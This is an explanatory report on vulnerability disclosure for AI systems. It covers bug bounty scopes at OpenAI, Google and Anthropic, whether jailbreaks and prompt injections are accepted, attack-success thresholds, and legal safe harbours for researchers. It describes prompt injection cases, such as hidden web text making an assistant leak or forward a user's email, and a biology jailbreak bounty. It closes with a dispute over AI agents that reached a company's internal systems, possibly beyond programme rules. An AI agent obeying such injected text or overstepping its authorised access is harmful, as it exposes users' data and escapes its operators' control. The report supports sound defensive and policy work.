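| EU code of practice | Monitor models after release; give external evaluators access and do not retaliate against them | Developers that signed the safety and security chapter | Weaker proof of compliance with the AI Act, which carries fines | Commission's power to fine began August 2026 |
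| US consumer-protection law | Avoid unfair or deceptive security practices; the FTC has faulted firms with no process for outside reports | Most US businesses | FTC complaint and order | In force; the five complaints concern ordinary security flaws |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Report exploited vulnerabilities; later, also have a disclosure policy and a contact address | Makers of digital products sold in the EU | Fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of turnover | Reporting duty since September 2026; the rest from December 2027 |

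## Deciding which flaws may be reported

Before accepting reports, a developer has to decide which systems the programme covers, which kinds of flaw count, and how much proof a finder must send. The promises and laws described so far leave most of this to the developer. Companies have made very different choices, and they disagree most about jailbreaks.

### What AI vendors accept

Piao and colleagues found no reporting channel at 96 of 264 AI vendors and recorded which flaws the others would accept. They took the vendors from product lists kept by Gartner, a market research firm, and looked for each vendor's policy on bounty platforms, through web searches and in security.txt files, where a website can post its security contact. About 40% of the vendors ran a bounty programme, 16% ran an unpaid disclosure programme, and 8% gave just a contact address. Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI-specific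 flaws anywhere in their policies. Among companies that build the underlying models, the share was 48%.

These policies mentioned particular AI flaws 140 times, either to accept or to exclude them. Piao and colleagues' percentages vary slightly between passages, so the table uses their counts.

| Kind of flaw | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
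| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying or stealing a model) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (made-up facts) | 1 | 6 |

Vendors accept a flaw most readily when they define it by its result. None of them excluded flaws that expose another customer's data. They were less consistent about prompt injection, which is a method of attack that may or may not expose such data. The leaked email in the earlier example involved both prompt injection and a breach of someone's data, so it would help the finder to start the report with the leaked email and then explain the hidden text.

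Eight vendors explained an exclusion by saying the flaw had no demonstrable impact, and seven by saying the model was behaving as expected. Five cited results that nobody could reproduce, and four considered the risk low. Only two, one of them OpenAI, argued that they could not patch the flaw, although that argument gets much of the attention in debates about jailbreaks.

The counts are so small that if one of the eight vendors that excluded jailbreaks started accepting them, the share accepting them would rise from 27% to 36%. The counts also leave out the 115 vendors that had a reporting channel but did not mention AI flaws, some of which accept reports of such flaws anyway. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, patched a prompt injection flaw that let an attacker run code through its agent. Its policy did not mention AI, so a researcher could not have known in advance that Cursor would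 accept the report.

Piao and colleagues also checked whether vendors were asking for reports of the kinds of flaw that cause trouble in practice. They linked 320 incidents (319 in their results) from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, to 47 of the vendors. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of the incidents and misinformation another 15%, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports of such problems. Security attacks and failures of capability or robustness together made up 29%, and privacy breaches 11%. These were the incidents closest to what most policies accept.

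This evidence for a wider scope is weaker than it first appears, because the database depends heavily on news reports, and journalists notice an offensive chatbot more easily than a data theft that the company quietly fixed. A bounty also makes most sense for flaws that take skill to find, whereas anyone can come across a false answer. Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors at least track these problems through a separate reporting route and by monitoring use, but do not ask vendors to put them in scope.

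### OpenAI's scope, line by line

Piao and colleagues, who finished collecting policies in August 2025, counted OpenAI among eight vendors that directed reports of AI flaws to a separate, unpaid channel. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty of March 2026 made some of these flaws eligible for payment.

The longest part of its scope concerns agents, products that act on a user's behalf. They include the Atlas browser and the coding tool Codex, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. OpenAI accepts four kinds of report here, or three with a condition attached:

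- An attacker's text hijacks a victim's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive information. The attack must work at least 50% of the time.
- An OpenAI agent does something forbidden on OpenAI's own website "at scale". OpenAI gives no example, but an agent that opened thousands of accounts would presumably count.
- An agent takes some other potentially harmful action. The report must point to "plausible and material harm", so an agent that deletes a user's files has a better chance than one that books the wrong restaurant.
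- Tests may involve MCP, the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to outside tools. Testers must then obey the terms of service of whoever runs the tool. If a calendar company forbids security testing, a researcher can't use its live service to show that a calendar entry hijacks the agent.

OpenAI's programme also covers model outputs that return proprietary information related to reasoning, and flaws that expose other proprietary information of OpenAI's. It covers account and platform integrity too, including ways to get round controls on automated use, fake the signals that make an account look trustworthy, or escape a ban. Flaws that give someone data or features beyond their permissions fall under the older security programme instead.

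OpenAI excludes jailbreaks. It also excludes ways around its content policy that have no demonstrable effect on safety or abuse, such as those that produce rude language or information that is easy to find with a search engine. It may consider other flaws case by case if they create "direct paths to user harm" and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

Most of the flaws OpenAI accepts would hurt the company or its customers, as the commercial incentives described earlier would predict. The programme excludes jailbreaks, including any that produce instructions for a nerve agent. The case-by-case clause is little help there, because the harm is not to the user and the fix may be neither quick nor discrete.

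OpenAI does pay for some of these jailbreaks, but through a separate private programme with a much narrower scope. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) covered only GPT-5.5 in the desktop version of Codex. Participants had to find a single prompt that made the model answer five set biology questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation. This gave them a precise definition of success, but a prompt that worked for only four questions could earn no more than a discretionary award, and one that worked on the same model in ordinary ChatGPT was out of scope. OpenAI has since made the programme permanent for its frontier models from GPT-5.6 onwards. That partly addresses Barton-Cooper and Gleave's complaint that such programmes open for only a month or two at a time, though the programme still covers only biology.

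### Why Google keeps jailbreaks out

Few companies accepted reports of jailbreaks even a year earlier. When the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI developers on safety, compared seven of them in mid-2025, only Anthropic had a bounty for universal jailbreaks. Google accepted reports of several other kinds of attack on its models but excluded jailbreaks, and it has explained why in some detail.

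Google (2023) initially excluded harm that was "already possible with other tools", such as answering a harmful question when the answer was already online. A year later, Brown and Jaycox (2024), in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, wrote that the company had received more than 140 reports about its generative AI products. About one in six led a product team to make a change, a rate similar to that of Google's other bounty programmes. AI reports therefore need not be less useful than ordinary ones, at least when the scope is narrow.

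Brown and Jaycox gave three reasons for excluding jailbreaks. A jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, which makes its impact hard to assess. It is also hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are really the same, which matters because Google pays only the first person to report a flaw. Finally, a model may have infinitely many jailbreaks, so stopping them all "may be completely infeasible".

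A jailbreak that makes a chatbot swear affects only the user's own session, but one that produces weapons instructions can help the user harm other people. Duplicate reports are a real problem because rewording a jailbreak takes seconds, and paying for each wording as a new flaw would be very expensive. OpenAI's biology programme avoids most of this problem by paying its full prize only to the first person whose prompt answers all five questions.

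The argument from infinity would also rule out paying for prompt injections, which developers may never eliminate, yet Google pays for reports of their worst consequences. Its AI bounty, opened in October 2025, excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues in themselves, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. It does accept attacks that change a victim's account or data, leak sensitive information without the user's approval, steal a model's parameters or persistently manipulate a victim's AI environment. For example, hidden text is in scope if it makes Gemini forward the user's mail, but not if it only changes Gemini's writing style. Google could treat jailbreaks the same way, accepting only those with serious results.

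Google directs reports of content problems to the feedback buttons inside its products instead. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, explain that the buttons capture details such as the user's context and the model version, which Google's safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model. This is a sensible answer to a problem Brown and Jaycox had described. They sometimes could not reproduce a flaw even from a well-written report with a clear video, because closely related models respond differently and fine-tuning changes over time.

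Barton-Cooper and Gleave tested Google's feedback buttons. A user can mark a response with a thumbs-down and choose a label such as "Offensive/Unsafe", but gets no acknowledgement and cannot follow what happens next. A separate form for legal complaints carries a warning that submitting it does not guarantee any action. The buttons are probably adequate for reporting a single biased or false answer, but someone who finds a universal jailbreak can only send Google an example of it. Neither the buttons nor the form has a place to explain the method, which is what Google most needs to know.

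### The case for accepting dangerous content

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that excluding jailbreaks leaves finders outside the private programmes with no safe option. Posting a powerful jailbreak online could help criminals before the developer has blocked it. Finders may have to look for a personal contact on the right team, which is how Barton-Cooper and Gleave say they have drawn attention to their own findings. They want developers to accept jailbreak reports year-round for many kinds of harm, including weapons and cyberattacks.

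*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes that every lab pay for examples of a model giving substantial help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks. Labs would also pay when a model tries to help with something obviously very harmful but gets the facts wrong. This makes reports easier to judge, because a safeguard has failed as soon as the model starts to cooperate, and staff can see that without asking a chemist whether the model's instructions would work. However, many more reports would qualify, most of them about answers too poor to hurt anyone.

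Both proposals treat reading a report and paying for it as one decision, but a developer can decide them separately. Google's difficulty with duplicates matters mainly for payment. Anthropic pays nothing for reports sent through its open channel for cyber jailbreaks, so it doesn't have to decide which of two similar prompts deserves the money. A developer that thinks jailbreaks are unsuitable for a bounty can still give people an address for reporting them and reply to those who do.

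Even an unpaid channel needs some filter, because otherwise the developer will collect working attacks and dangerous answers that it has to guard. Google's 2023 test and OpenAI's remark about search engines both suggest a useful one, which is how much the answer adds to what a person could already find easily. This filter needs careful wording, because a model that gathers scattered facts from twenty public papers and puts them in the right order may give real help even if every fact is online.

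Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AI Security Institute came down broadly in favour of programmes for jailbreaks, or safeguard bypasses, in September 2025. The aim of the AI Security Institute's *From bugs to bypasses*, a joint post with the NCSC, was to explore how far methods from cyber security could reduce the risks of generative AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* lists the principles that the agencies proposed:

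- Define the scope clearly, so that participants understand what success looks like.
- Review the safeguards internally, and deal with the weaknesses this uncovers, before opening the programme.
- Make reports easy to track and reproduce, for instance with unique IDs and tools for copying and sharing.

They also require some groundwork. Rowe's *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* summarises the advice that a developer without mature security management and disclosure processes might mishandle the bypasses people report. The agencies drew on the institute's work evaluating safeguards and judging a public contest to attack AI agents, and on the NCSC's own research. They did not test the advice by comparing programmes that followed the principles with programmes that did not.

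OpenAI's biology programme meets the principle on clear scope better than its Safety Bug Bounty, because nobody can know beforehand what the bounty's "case by case" will include. Flaws reported through Google's thumbs-down button are easy to reproduce but hard to track. The NCSC's older *Vulnerability disclosure Toolkit v2*, on which the agencies built, recommended giving every report a reference number that both sides could use. Google could add one to its feedback form without changing its bounty.

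The agencies left some of the hardest questions open, including how public such programmes should be and how to judge a bypass when nobody knows where the model will be used. They also warned that running a programme does not automatically make a model safer.

### How often must an attack work?

A developer also has to decide how reliably an attack must work before it counts. OpenAI sets the threshold at 50% for prompt injections that hijack agents. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* calls this far too high, because a terrorist group needs only one successful jailbreak. The threshold doesn't cover jailbreaks, which OpenAI excludes, but the same reasoning applies to prompt injection.

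Suppose that hidden text on a web page makes an assistant leak its user's email in 5% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that 60 in a row all fail is 0.95<sup>60</sup>, or a little under 5%. The chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.95<sup>60</sup> ≈ 95%.

If an attack placed on a web page works about 5% of the time and 10,000 people's assistants read the page, the attacker can expect about 500 leaks. Another attack might work 60% of the time but need a message written specially for each victim. If it reaches 20 people, the attacker can expect 12 leaks. OpenAI's threshold would accept the second attack and reject the first.

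The calculation makes the strong assumption that attempts succeed or fail independently. The hidden text might instead always work on the 5% of users who have a certain setting switched on, and never on anyone else. Sixty attempts against one randomly chosen user would then succeed only 5% of the time, because every attempt on the same user would have the same result. Sixty attempts against 60 randomly chosen users would still succeed at least once about 95% of the time. The calculation therefore works well for a web page with many visitors and less well for an attack on one chosen person. It also doesn't account for the developer noticing the failed attempts and blocking the page.

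The developer's first argument for a threshold is that reports take work to check. Brown and Jaycox describe Google staff who cannot reproduce a reported flaw and do not know whether they are doing something wrong, the report is mistaken, or the flaw "just happens about once every hundred times". The table shows how many runs staff need for a 95% chance of seeing a genuine flaw at least once, and assumes for illustration that each run takes five minutes.

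| How often the attack works | Runs needed | Staff time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 25 minutes |
| 5% | 59 | about 5 hours |
| 1% | 299 | about 25 hours |

Staff must then repeat much of this work after the fix. If an attack used to work half the time, five clean runs are good evidence that something has changed. But 60 clean runs are weaker evidence if the attack used to work only 5% of the time, because an ineffective fix would still produce that result nearly one time in twenty.

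A reliable demonstration also helps developers repair the flaw. OpenAI's security programme pays a bonus for better-documented reports because a dependable proof of concept isolates the bug, shows when an attacker can exploit it and demonstrates its impact (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*).

These reasons justify demanding evidence more than they justify demanding a success rate of 50%. A script can run 300 attempts overnight, and according to the same article, OpenAI's engineers already use the company's models to reproduce vulnerabilities and test fixes. The finder can also do much of the counting. Suppose the finder runs the assistant 60 times on the page with the hidden text and sees three leaks, then runs it 1,000 times on the same page without the text and sees one. If leaks happened without the hidden text only once in a thousand runs,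 three or more in 60 would occur by chance in about one in 30,000 such tests, so the attack is almost certainly real, though unreliable.

OpenAI's detailed rules come closer to this than its announcement does. According to the Forum post, they require issues to be "consistently reproducible" but also "accept partial or probabilistic exploits if the result is still high impact". The researcher must show that the result was not a fluke. Someone who reads only the announcement could reasonably decide not to report an attack that works 5% of the time, even though OpenAI would want to see it. A clearer rule would ask for the number of attempts and successes, and accept a lower success rate when an attacker can easily repeat the attack or when a single success does irreversible damage.

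### Choices for a scope writer

A list of systems is simplest when the company controls everything on it, but many AI products run on another company's model. Piao and colleagues point out that a researcher may not know which company can fix the flaw. They advise vendors that build on others' models either to forward reports or to name the AI services they use and direct researchers to the right policy. If the companies keep sending researchers to each other, neither has defined its list properly. Companies also need to update their lists as they release new products. OpenAI plans short campaigns for newly launched features, which is one way to avoid rejecting a serious report because the list is out of date.

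The writer can define the kinds of flaw by method, such as jailbreaking, or by result, such as a leaked mailbox. Results are usually the better choice, as Google's scope illustrates. If a programme defines flaws by method, staff and finders may agree on what an attack did and still argue over whether to call it a jailbreak.

Developers need a channel for reports of dangerous content, even if their bounty excludes it. The clearest sign that this channel is missing is many people posting working jailbreaks on social media and saying they tried to report them. A few such posts prove little, because some people will post for attention whatever the developer does.

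A developer can require too little proof with each report, or too much. On 1 October 2026 Google suspended its bounty for open-source software until 2027 because of a surge in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). Its separate AI bounty stayed open. The suspended programme already had a fairly specific list of systems, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that Google was asking for too little evidence. Requirements that are too strict are harder to notice, because many people who find flaws will give up without reporting them. A developer can look for such requirements by comparing attacks in its logs with reports it earlier rejected as unreliable.

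The writer must also choose when to open the programme. Google does not reward reports of issues it already knows about. This rule is common and fair, but outsiders can't see the list of known issues. A developer that skips the internal review the British agencies recommend will spend its first months telling people that their reports were unnecessary. If most early reports describe flaws that staff had already recorded, the programme opened too soon.

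Every scope leaves some room for judgement, because a developer can't foresee every flaw. If it leaves too much, finders have to guess which reports will be accepted. The Forum post suggests publishing examples of accepted and rejected reports, with reasons but without details that would help an attacker. If experienced researchers still can't predict which reports a developer will accept, the developer should rewrite the scope.

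## Protecting researchers from lawsuits and account bans

A developer can publish a scope listing the flaws it wants to hear about and still sue a researcher or close the account they used for testing. To prevent this, researchers depend on a safe harbour, a promise or law that protects good-faith research from punishment. Several large developers offer one for conventional security testing, but often leave out tests of how a model behaves. Some risks also come from people the developer doesn't control.

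### What a tester risks

Researchers are most likely to get into trouble for breaking a developer's terms of service, which every account holder accepts and which include a usage policy listing forbidden requests. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, found that the terms of popular systems prohibited jailbreaking and other attempts to get past safeguards. Asking a chatbot for a bomb recipe breaks the same rule whether the person is testing if it refuses or wants to build the bomb. The developer can then sue the researcher, or close the account without giving a reason.

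Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, with most of the suspensions at Midjourney. Without warning or explanation, Midjourney repeatedly suspended their co-author Reid Southen, an artist who had helped to show that its image generator copied existing works. Suspended users got no refunds, so the cost soon reached hundreds of dollars, and blocks on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts. Longpre and colleagues keep most of the other cases anonymous and do not count them, so it is hard to tell how common suspensions were.

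A suspension can end more than one project, because researchers use the same account for other work. Some researchers told Longpre and colleagues that they saw a temptation to study milder attacks, or to stick to text when images mattered more. These informal conversations may understate the problem, because they included only people who had gone ahead with their research. Researchers can avoid bans by downloading a model such as Meta's Llama and running it on their own machines, but they learn little that way about the safeguards on a commercial chatbot.

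Lawsuits are rarer than account bans but much more expensive. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. It carries criminal penalties and lets victims sue. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are allowed to look at information do not break this law by looking at it for a forbidden purpose. That helps someone who jailbreaks a chatbot from a paid account, because the account gives them access. But the court left open whether a contract can set the limits of access, so a developer could still argue that its terms do. A civil suit usually requires losses of at least $5,000, which a company can easily spend investigating what a tester did.

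Copyright law adds another risk because Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids bypassing technical locks that control access to copyrighted works. A developer might argue that its model is a copyrighted work and that its safeguards are technical locks. Bypassing a lock can be a crime if done wilfully and for "private financial gain". Someone seeking a bounty arguably meets that description, so a developer that offers money for jailbreaks should also permit them.

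Longpre and colleagues cite OpenAI's argument in February 2024 that the New York Times had in effect hacked ChatGPT to gather evidence for its copyright lawsuit. OpenAI made this argument in its own defence, against a litigant rather than an independent researcher. The episode shows that a developer may describe unusual prompting as hacking, but it does not show that a court would agree.

Some content, such as sexual images of children, is illegal to create or possess, whatever the purpose. A tester might generate such images while checking whether an image model refuses to make them. Longpre and colleagues think these tests may need legislation to protect them. In November 2025, the British government proposed a law that would let it authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to run such tests.

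Even a small chance of a lawsuit can outweigh a typical reward. Walshe and Simpson found that the average reward for a medium-severity flaw was $786. If defending a lawsuit costs $100,000, a 1% chance of one costs the researcher $1,000 on average. Someone who reports a flaw without pay has even less reason to take that risk.

### What the Justice Department will not prosecute

In May 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) for good-faith security research. It defined such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm. The researcher must also use the results primarily to promote security or safety. The policy does not protect someone who finds a flaw and demands money to keep quiet about it.

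The policy applies only to the CFAA, so it doesn't cover crimes under section 1201 or the possession of illegal images. It does not stop a company from suing. The department can change the policy without asking Congress, and a defendant cannot enforce it in court.

It also does not bind state prosecutors, who can bring charges under state computer-crime laws. In 2021 Missouri's governor called for the prosecution of a newspaper reporter who had found teachers' Social Security numbers in the source code of a state website. The newspaper had told the state about the problem and held its story until the state fixed it. The reporter waited about four months before the local prosecutor declined to bring charges.

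For AI, the main difficulty is the phrase "security flaw or vulnerability". It clearly covers the assistant's leak of an email after reading hidden text. It doesn't cover a chatbot that gives racist advice, and a jailbreak that produces weapons instructions is a borderline case. Longpre and colleagues broadened the department's definition to include any unwanted behaviour that a usage policy forbids, but only for their own proposal, which does not bind prosecutors.

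### The copyright exemption that researchers did not get

Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt some activities from section 1201, on the advice of the Copyright Office. An existing exemption for security research lets researchers bypass locks on devices they have lawfully acquired, or on other people's computers with the owner's authorisation. A commercial chatbot runs on the developer's computers, so a researcher who relies on this exemption needs the developer's permission.

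A 2023 petition sought a new exemption from section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act for research into bias in generative AI, and the proposal later expanded to other trustworthiness research. The chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee supported extending protection to AI safety research. The Librarian of Congress rejected the exemption in October 2024. The Copyright Office had concluded that researchers were hindered mainly by account closures and restrictive terms of service, which companies could impose even if section 1201 did not exist.

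The refusal was better for researchers than it looked, because the office's reasoning suggests that ordinary prompting often doesn't bypass any lock that copyright law protects, and so needs no exemption. However, a court could disagree, and researchers still have no clear rule to point to. The next round of exemptions is due in October 2027. Even if researchers win one then, a developer will still be able to ban them for the testing it covers.

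### A legal promise and a technical one

Longpre and colleagues made their proposal in March 2024, after comparing the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta ran security bounties, and some developers had safe harbours, but these mostly covered traditional problems such as unauthorised access to accounts. Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether someone had acted in good faith. Only Google and Inflection gave users any explanation of how they had enforced their policies. The researchers found an appeals process at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney, but none at the other four.

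They asked developers to make two promises. The first was a legal safe harbour, under which a developer would not sue or threaten anyone who did good-faith research and followed its disclosure policy. The developer would treat the research as authorised under the CFAA, give up its claims under section 1201, and waive any terms of use that forbade the work. If somebody else sued, it would make it known that the researcher had acted in good faith.

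Under a technical safe harbour, the developer would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts used for such research. It would offer research access with independent review, run a transparent appeals process and restore accounts it had closed by mistake. It would also promise not to restrict research on the grounds that the results might hurt the company. In return, researchers would have to report flaws promptly, usually keep the details private for up to 90 days, and stop testing as soon as they came across other people's data.

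Longpre and colleagues argue that criminals could not gain protection just by claiming to be researchers, because protection would depend on a person's conduct, judged afterwards. Anyone who stole data or ignored the rules would have no safe harbour, and researchers might have to justify their actions in court.

The argument that protecting researchers does not help criminals is convincing for lawsuits, because a promise not to sue researchers can exclude criminals. It is less convincing for account bans. If an account keeps asking about nerve agents, the developer has to decide quickly whether to cut it off, because a review the following month cannot take back information the user has already received.

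Longpre and colleagues recognise this difficulty and suggest two ways round it. One is to let universities or non-profits approve researchers in advance. Each organisation would have its own access keys and answer for any misuse of them. The University of Michigan did something similar for researchers who wanted Meta's social media data. But the developer could pick a few friendly partners and leave out its critics.

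Developers can instead ban accounts first and hear appeals afterwards, which may take less staff time than it sounds. If a developer closes 20,000 accounts in a month and 3% of the owners appeal, reading the 600 appeals at 20 minutes each would take 200 hours, or five weeks' work for one person. Criminals could appeal too, but they would have to explain what they were testing and show that they had reported it. For the most dangerous subjects, advance approval is still safer, since a successful appeal does not help anyone harmed in the meantime.

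### What has changed since

OpenAI responded to a pre-publication draft of the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* by extending its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though it was unclear exactly what those phrases covered. The paper treats Cohere as another partial exception. Cohere allowed people to stress-test its models and attack them with adversarial prompts if they disclosed their findings properly, but it made no explicit legal promise.

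More than 350 people signed an open letter in support of the proposal, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, who co-wrote the paper, then took the idea to policymakers. Their *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024) pointed out that Congress encouraged companies to protect security researchers but did not yet do the same for people who study AI safety. Europe's code of practice has since gone further, with a promise not to retaliate against external evaluators.

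Anthropic's bounty policy has changed less. In the version published on 7 May 2026, the company still reserves "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher acted in good faith, wording that Longpre and colleagues had criticised two years earlier. This version adds that Anthropic will generally presume good faith if a researcher follows the rules. Jailbreaks remain outside the programme, though Anthropic provides an email address for reporting them. The safe harbour covers people who "research and disclose vulnerabilities" under the policy, so someone who sends a jailbreak to that address cannot be sure of being protected.

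Anthropic has done more to lower technical barriers for some users. In October 2026 it expanded a programme that lets vetted security professionals use its most powerful models with fewer safeguards, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). Longpre and colleagues wanted a similar system of advance approval, but with an independent body choosing the researchers.

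### HackerOne's standard clause

When companies write their own safe harbours, researchers have to interpret a different text for every programme. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) announced a standard text for AI, the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, to go with one it had introduced for conventional software in 2022. A company that adopts the statement makes the promises in its own name.

The company first declares that good-faith AI research is authorised. Under the CFAA, a researcher who has permission is not acting without authorisation. The company then promises not to sue or report the researcher, even for bypassing technical measures that protect the AI system. This promise addresses the company's own claims under section 1201.

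But the promises cover only research reported while the programme is active. It is unclear whether they protect a researcher who tests a model for a month and finds nothing to report. A programme might also close between the test and the report.

The company also exempts researchers, "on a limited basis", from any term or usage policy that might interfere with their work, which should include the usual ban on jailbreaking. A researcher whose account was closed for a jailbreak would then have a good argument that the company was punishing conduct it had allowed. The argument might not succeed, because the statement never mentions account bans and terms of service often let a company close an account for any reason. HackerOne's text therefore provides a fairly complete legal safe harbour but only a small part of a technical one.

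HackerOne's definition of good faith closely follows the Justice Department's, with two useful changes. It covers any "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", which includes biased answers as well as data leaks. It also drops the word "solely", so a consultant who tests a model partly to attract clients could meet HackerOne's definition but fail the department's. The statement lists conduct that may not qualify, including withholding findings until someone pays, taking sensitive data and copying a model to build a competing product.

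The statement does not settle who judges good faith. In separate guidance, HackerOne advises companies to seek agreement with the researcher rather than decide alone, and advises both sides to look to best practice if they cannot agree. HackerOne does not appoint anyone to decide what best practice requires, so a company can still insist on its own view.

Under the same guidance, companies cannot withdraw protection retroactively. However, HackerOne adds that a person who acted in bad faith was never protected, so a company that changes its mind about a researcher can claim that the safe harbour never applied. The rule against retroactive withdrawal therefore protects researchers only as well as the rule on who judges bad faith. Both rules appear in the guidance, not in the statement that companies adopt.

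The table compares the statement with Anthropic's own policy.

| Question | HackerOne's AI statement | Anthropic's bounty policy, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Is the research authorised? | Yes, expressly | Not expressly; Anthropic promises not to take legal action |
| Does the company waive conflicting terms? | Yes, to a limited extent | No waiver |
| Who judges good faith? | Not stated; the guidance advises against leaving it to the company | Anthropic alone, with a presumption in favour of people who follow the rules |
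| What if the policy changes later? | Not stated; the guidance rules out retroactive removal | Flaws disclosed earlier stay under the earlier policy |
| Will the company speak up if someone else sues? | Yes, on request | No promise |
| Can the company close the account? | Not stated | Not stated |

Anthropic does better than HackerOne's statement on policy changes, because it puts the promise in the policy itself.

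It is hard to find an AI developer that has adopted HackerOne's text. HackerOne turns on its conventional safe harbour by default for new programmes, but companies have to select the AI version. HackerOne named no adopters at the launch. It listed Anthropic as a customer, but both safe harbour fields are blank in its record of Anthropic's May policy. OpenAI's 2024 extension is the nearest equivalent from a leading developer, and the European code makes a similar but narrower promise to evaluators. If HackerOne wants its text to become a standard, it could start by publishing a list of the companies that use it.

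### What a company cannot promise

A company can waive its own legal claims against researchers, but not anyone else's. Suppose a travel agency invites researchers to attack its chatbot, which uses another developer's model. The agency can authorise tests of the chatbot, but the developer may notice a stream of forbidden requests and suspend the agency's access. A customer whose booking details appear in a test could also complain to a privacy regulator.

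Prosecutors can bring charges without a company's consent. In a hacking case, however, the company's permission can be a good defence, because the offence usually depends on a lack of authorisation. Express authorisation therefore protects researchers better than a promise not to sue. It does not help with illegal images, since no company can authorise anyone to possess them.

A researcher in India who tests an American company's model on servers in Ireland may have to consider the laws of all three countries. Like the CFAA, Britain's Computer Misuse Act depends on whether access was authorised, so clear permission should help there too. But if a clause mentions only the CFAA and the DMCA, a British researcher must work out whether the company meant to give general permission or only to waive its rights under those two American laws.

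### Cathedral and Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic and Cathedral, a start-up that sells AI security tools, disagreed over whether a test had followed the rules. Former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency had founded Cathedral months earlier. The Washington Post saw a draft of Cathedral's report. *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a detailed summary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, sets out both companies' accounts.

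Cathedral says its AI agents found a way into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours, through business software from outside suppliers. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and Slack messages about advanced models. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with good practice. It reported its findings through Anthropic's programme and to the suppliers.

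Anthropic confirms that Cathedral reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems. These held some business contacts and basic account records, but the company says Cathedral did not reach Anthropic's model weights or AI code, or customers' conversations with Claude. It says Cathedral tried for several days to break into Anthropic's own software and failed before turning to the suppliers' products. A spokesperson said, "Our monitoring flagged some of Cathedral's activity before they reported it to us" (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). Anthropic cut off access the same day. It accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications, breaking some of the programme's rules and failing to disclose everything it had done.

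Parts of these accounts are compatible. The 12 hours may not include the days that Cathedral spent on Anthropic's own software. Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer at Cognition, read the report at the Post's request and thought Cathedral had found a significant problem. His opinion supports Cathedral on the value of the finding, but it doesn't settle whether Cathedral followed the rules. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, noted that nobody had independently settled the dispute and that Cathedral's report was still a draft.

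Some press reports call the arrangement a bounty programme and others call it a disclosure programme. They may well mean the same one, since Anthropic had closed its separate disclosure programme in May and sent people to the bounty (Anthropic, 2026). The reports do not name the rule that Cathedral supposedly broke, but if the May policy still applied in October, it could be any of several.

The policy limits researchers to the minimum needed to prove that a flaw exists. They must not deliberately view the content of any communications on Anthropic's systems, and must report any data they access by accident. Cathedral and Anthropic could disagree about how much the word "minimum" allows. One salary record proves that an intruder could read salaries, but Cathedral might argue that it had to enter several systems to show how far an intruder could go. Anthropic might reply that one system was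 enough. It is also unclear whether the Slack messages, which are on a supplier's servers, count as being "on Anthropic's systems".

Cathedral's decision to tell the suppliers is also hard to judge under this policy. Researchers must not tell any third party about a flaw until Anthropic confirms in writing that they may, yet they are free to report "similar vulnerabilities in other organizations' services". A supplier whose product contains the flaw is a third party, but it is also the firm that has to fix it. The policy should make clear whether researchers may warn that supplier without Anthropic's written confirmation.

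A clearer clause could have settled most of this beforehand. Anthropic could have listed the suppliers' systems that researchers were allowed to test, with the suppliers' agreement, and prohibited testing of all others. It could have let researchers take one record from each system as proof and required them to ask before going further. It could also have required anyone who tests with AI agents to keep a complete log and submit it with the report, because an agent can take thousands of actions overnight and its operator may not know about all of them. With a log, the two companies could have compared records and might have had much less to argue about.

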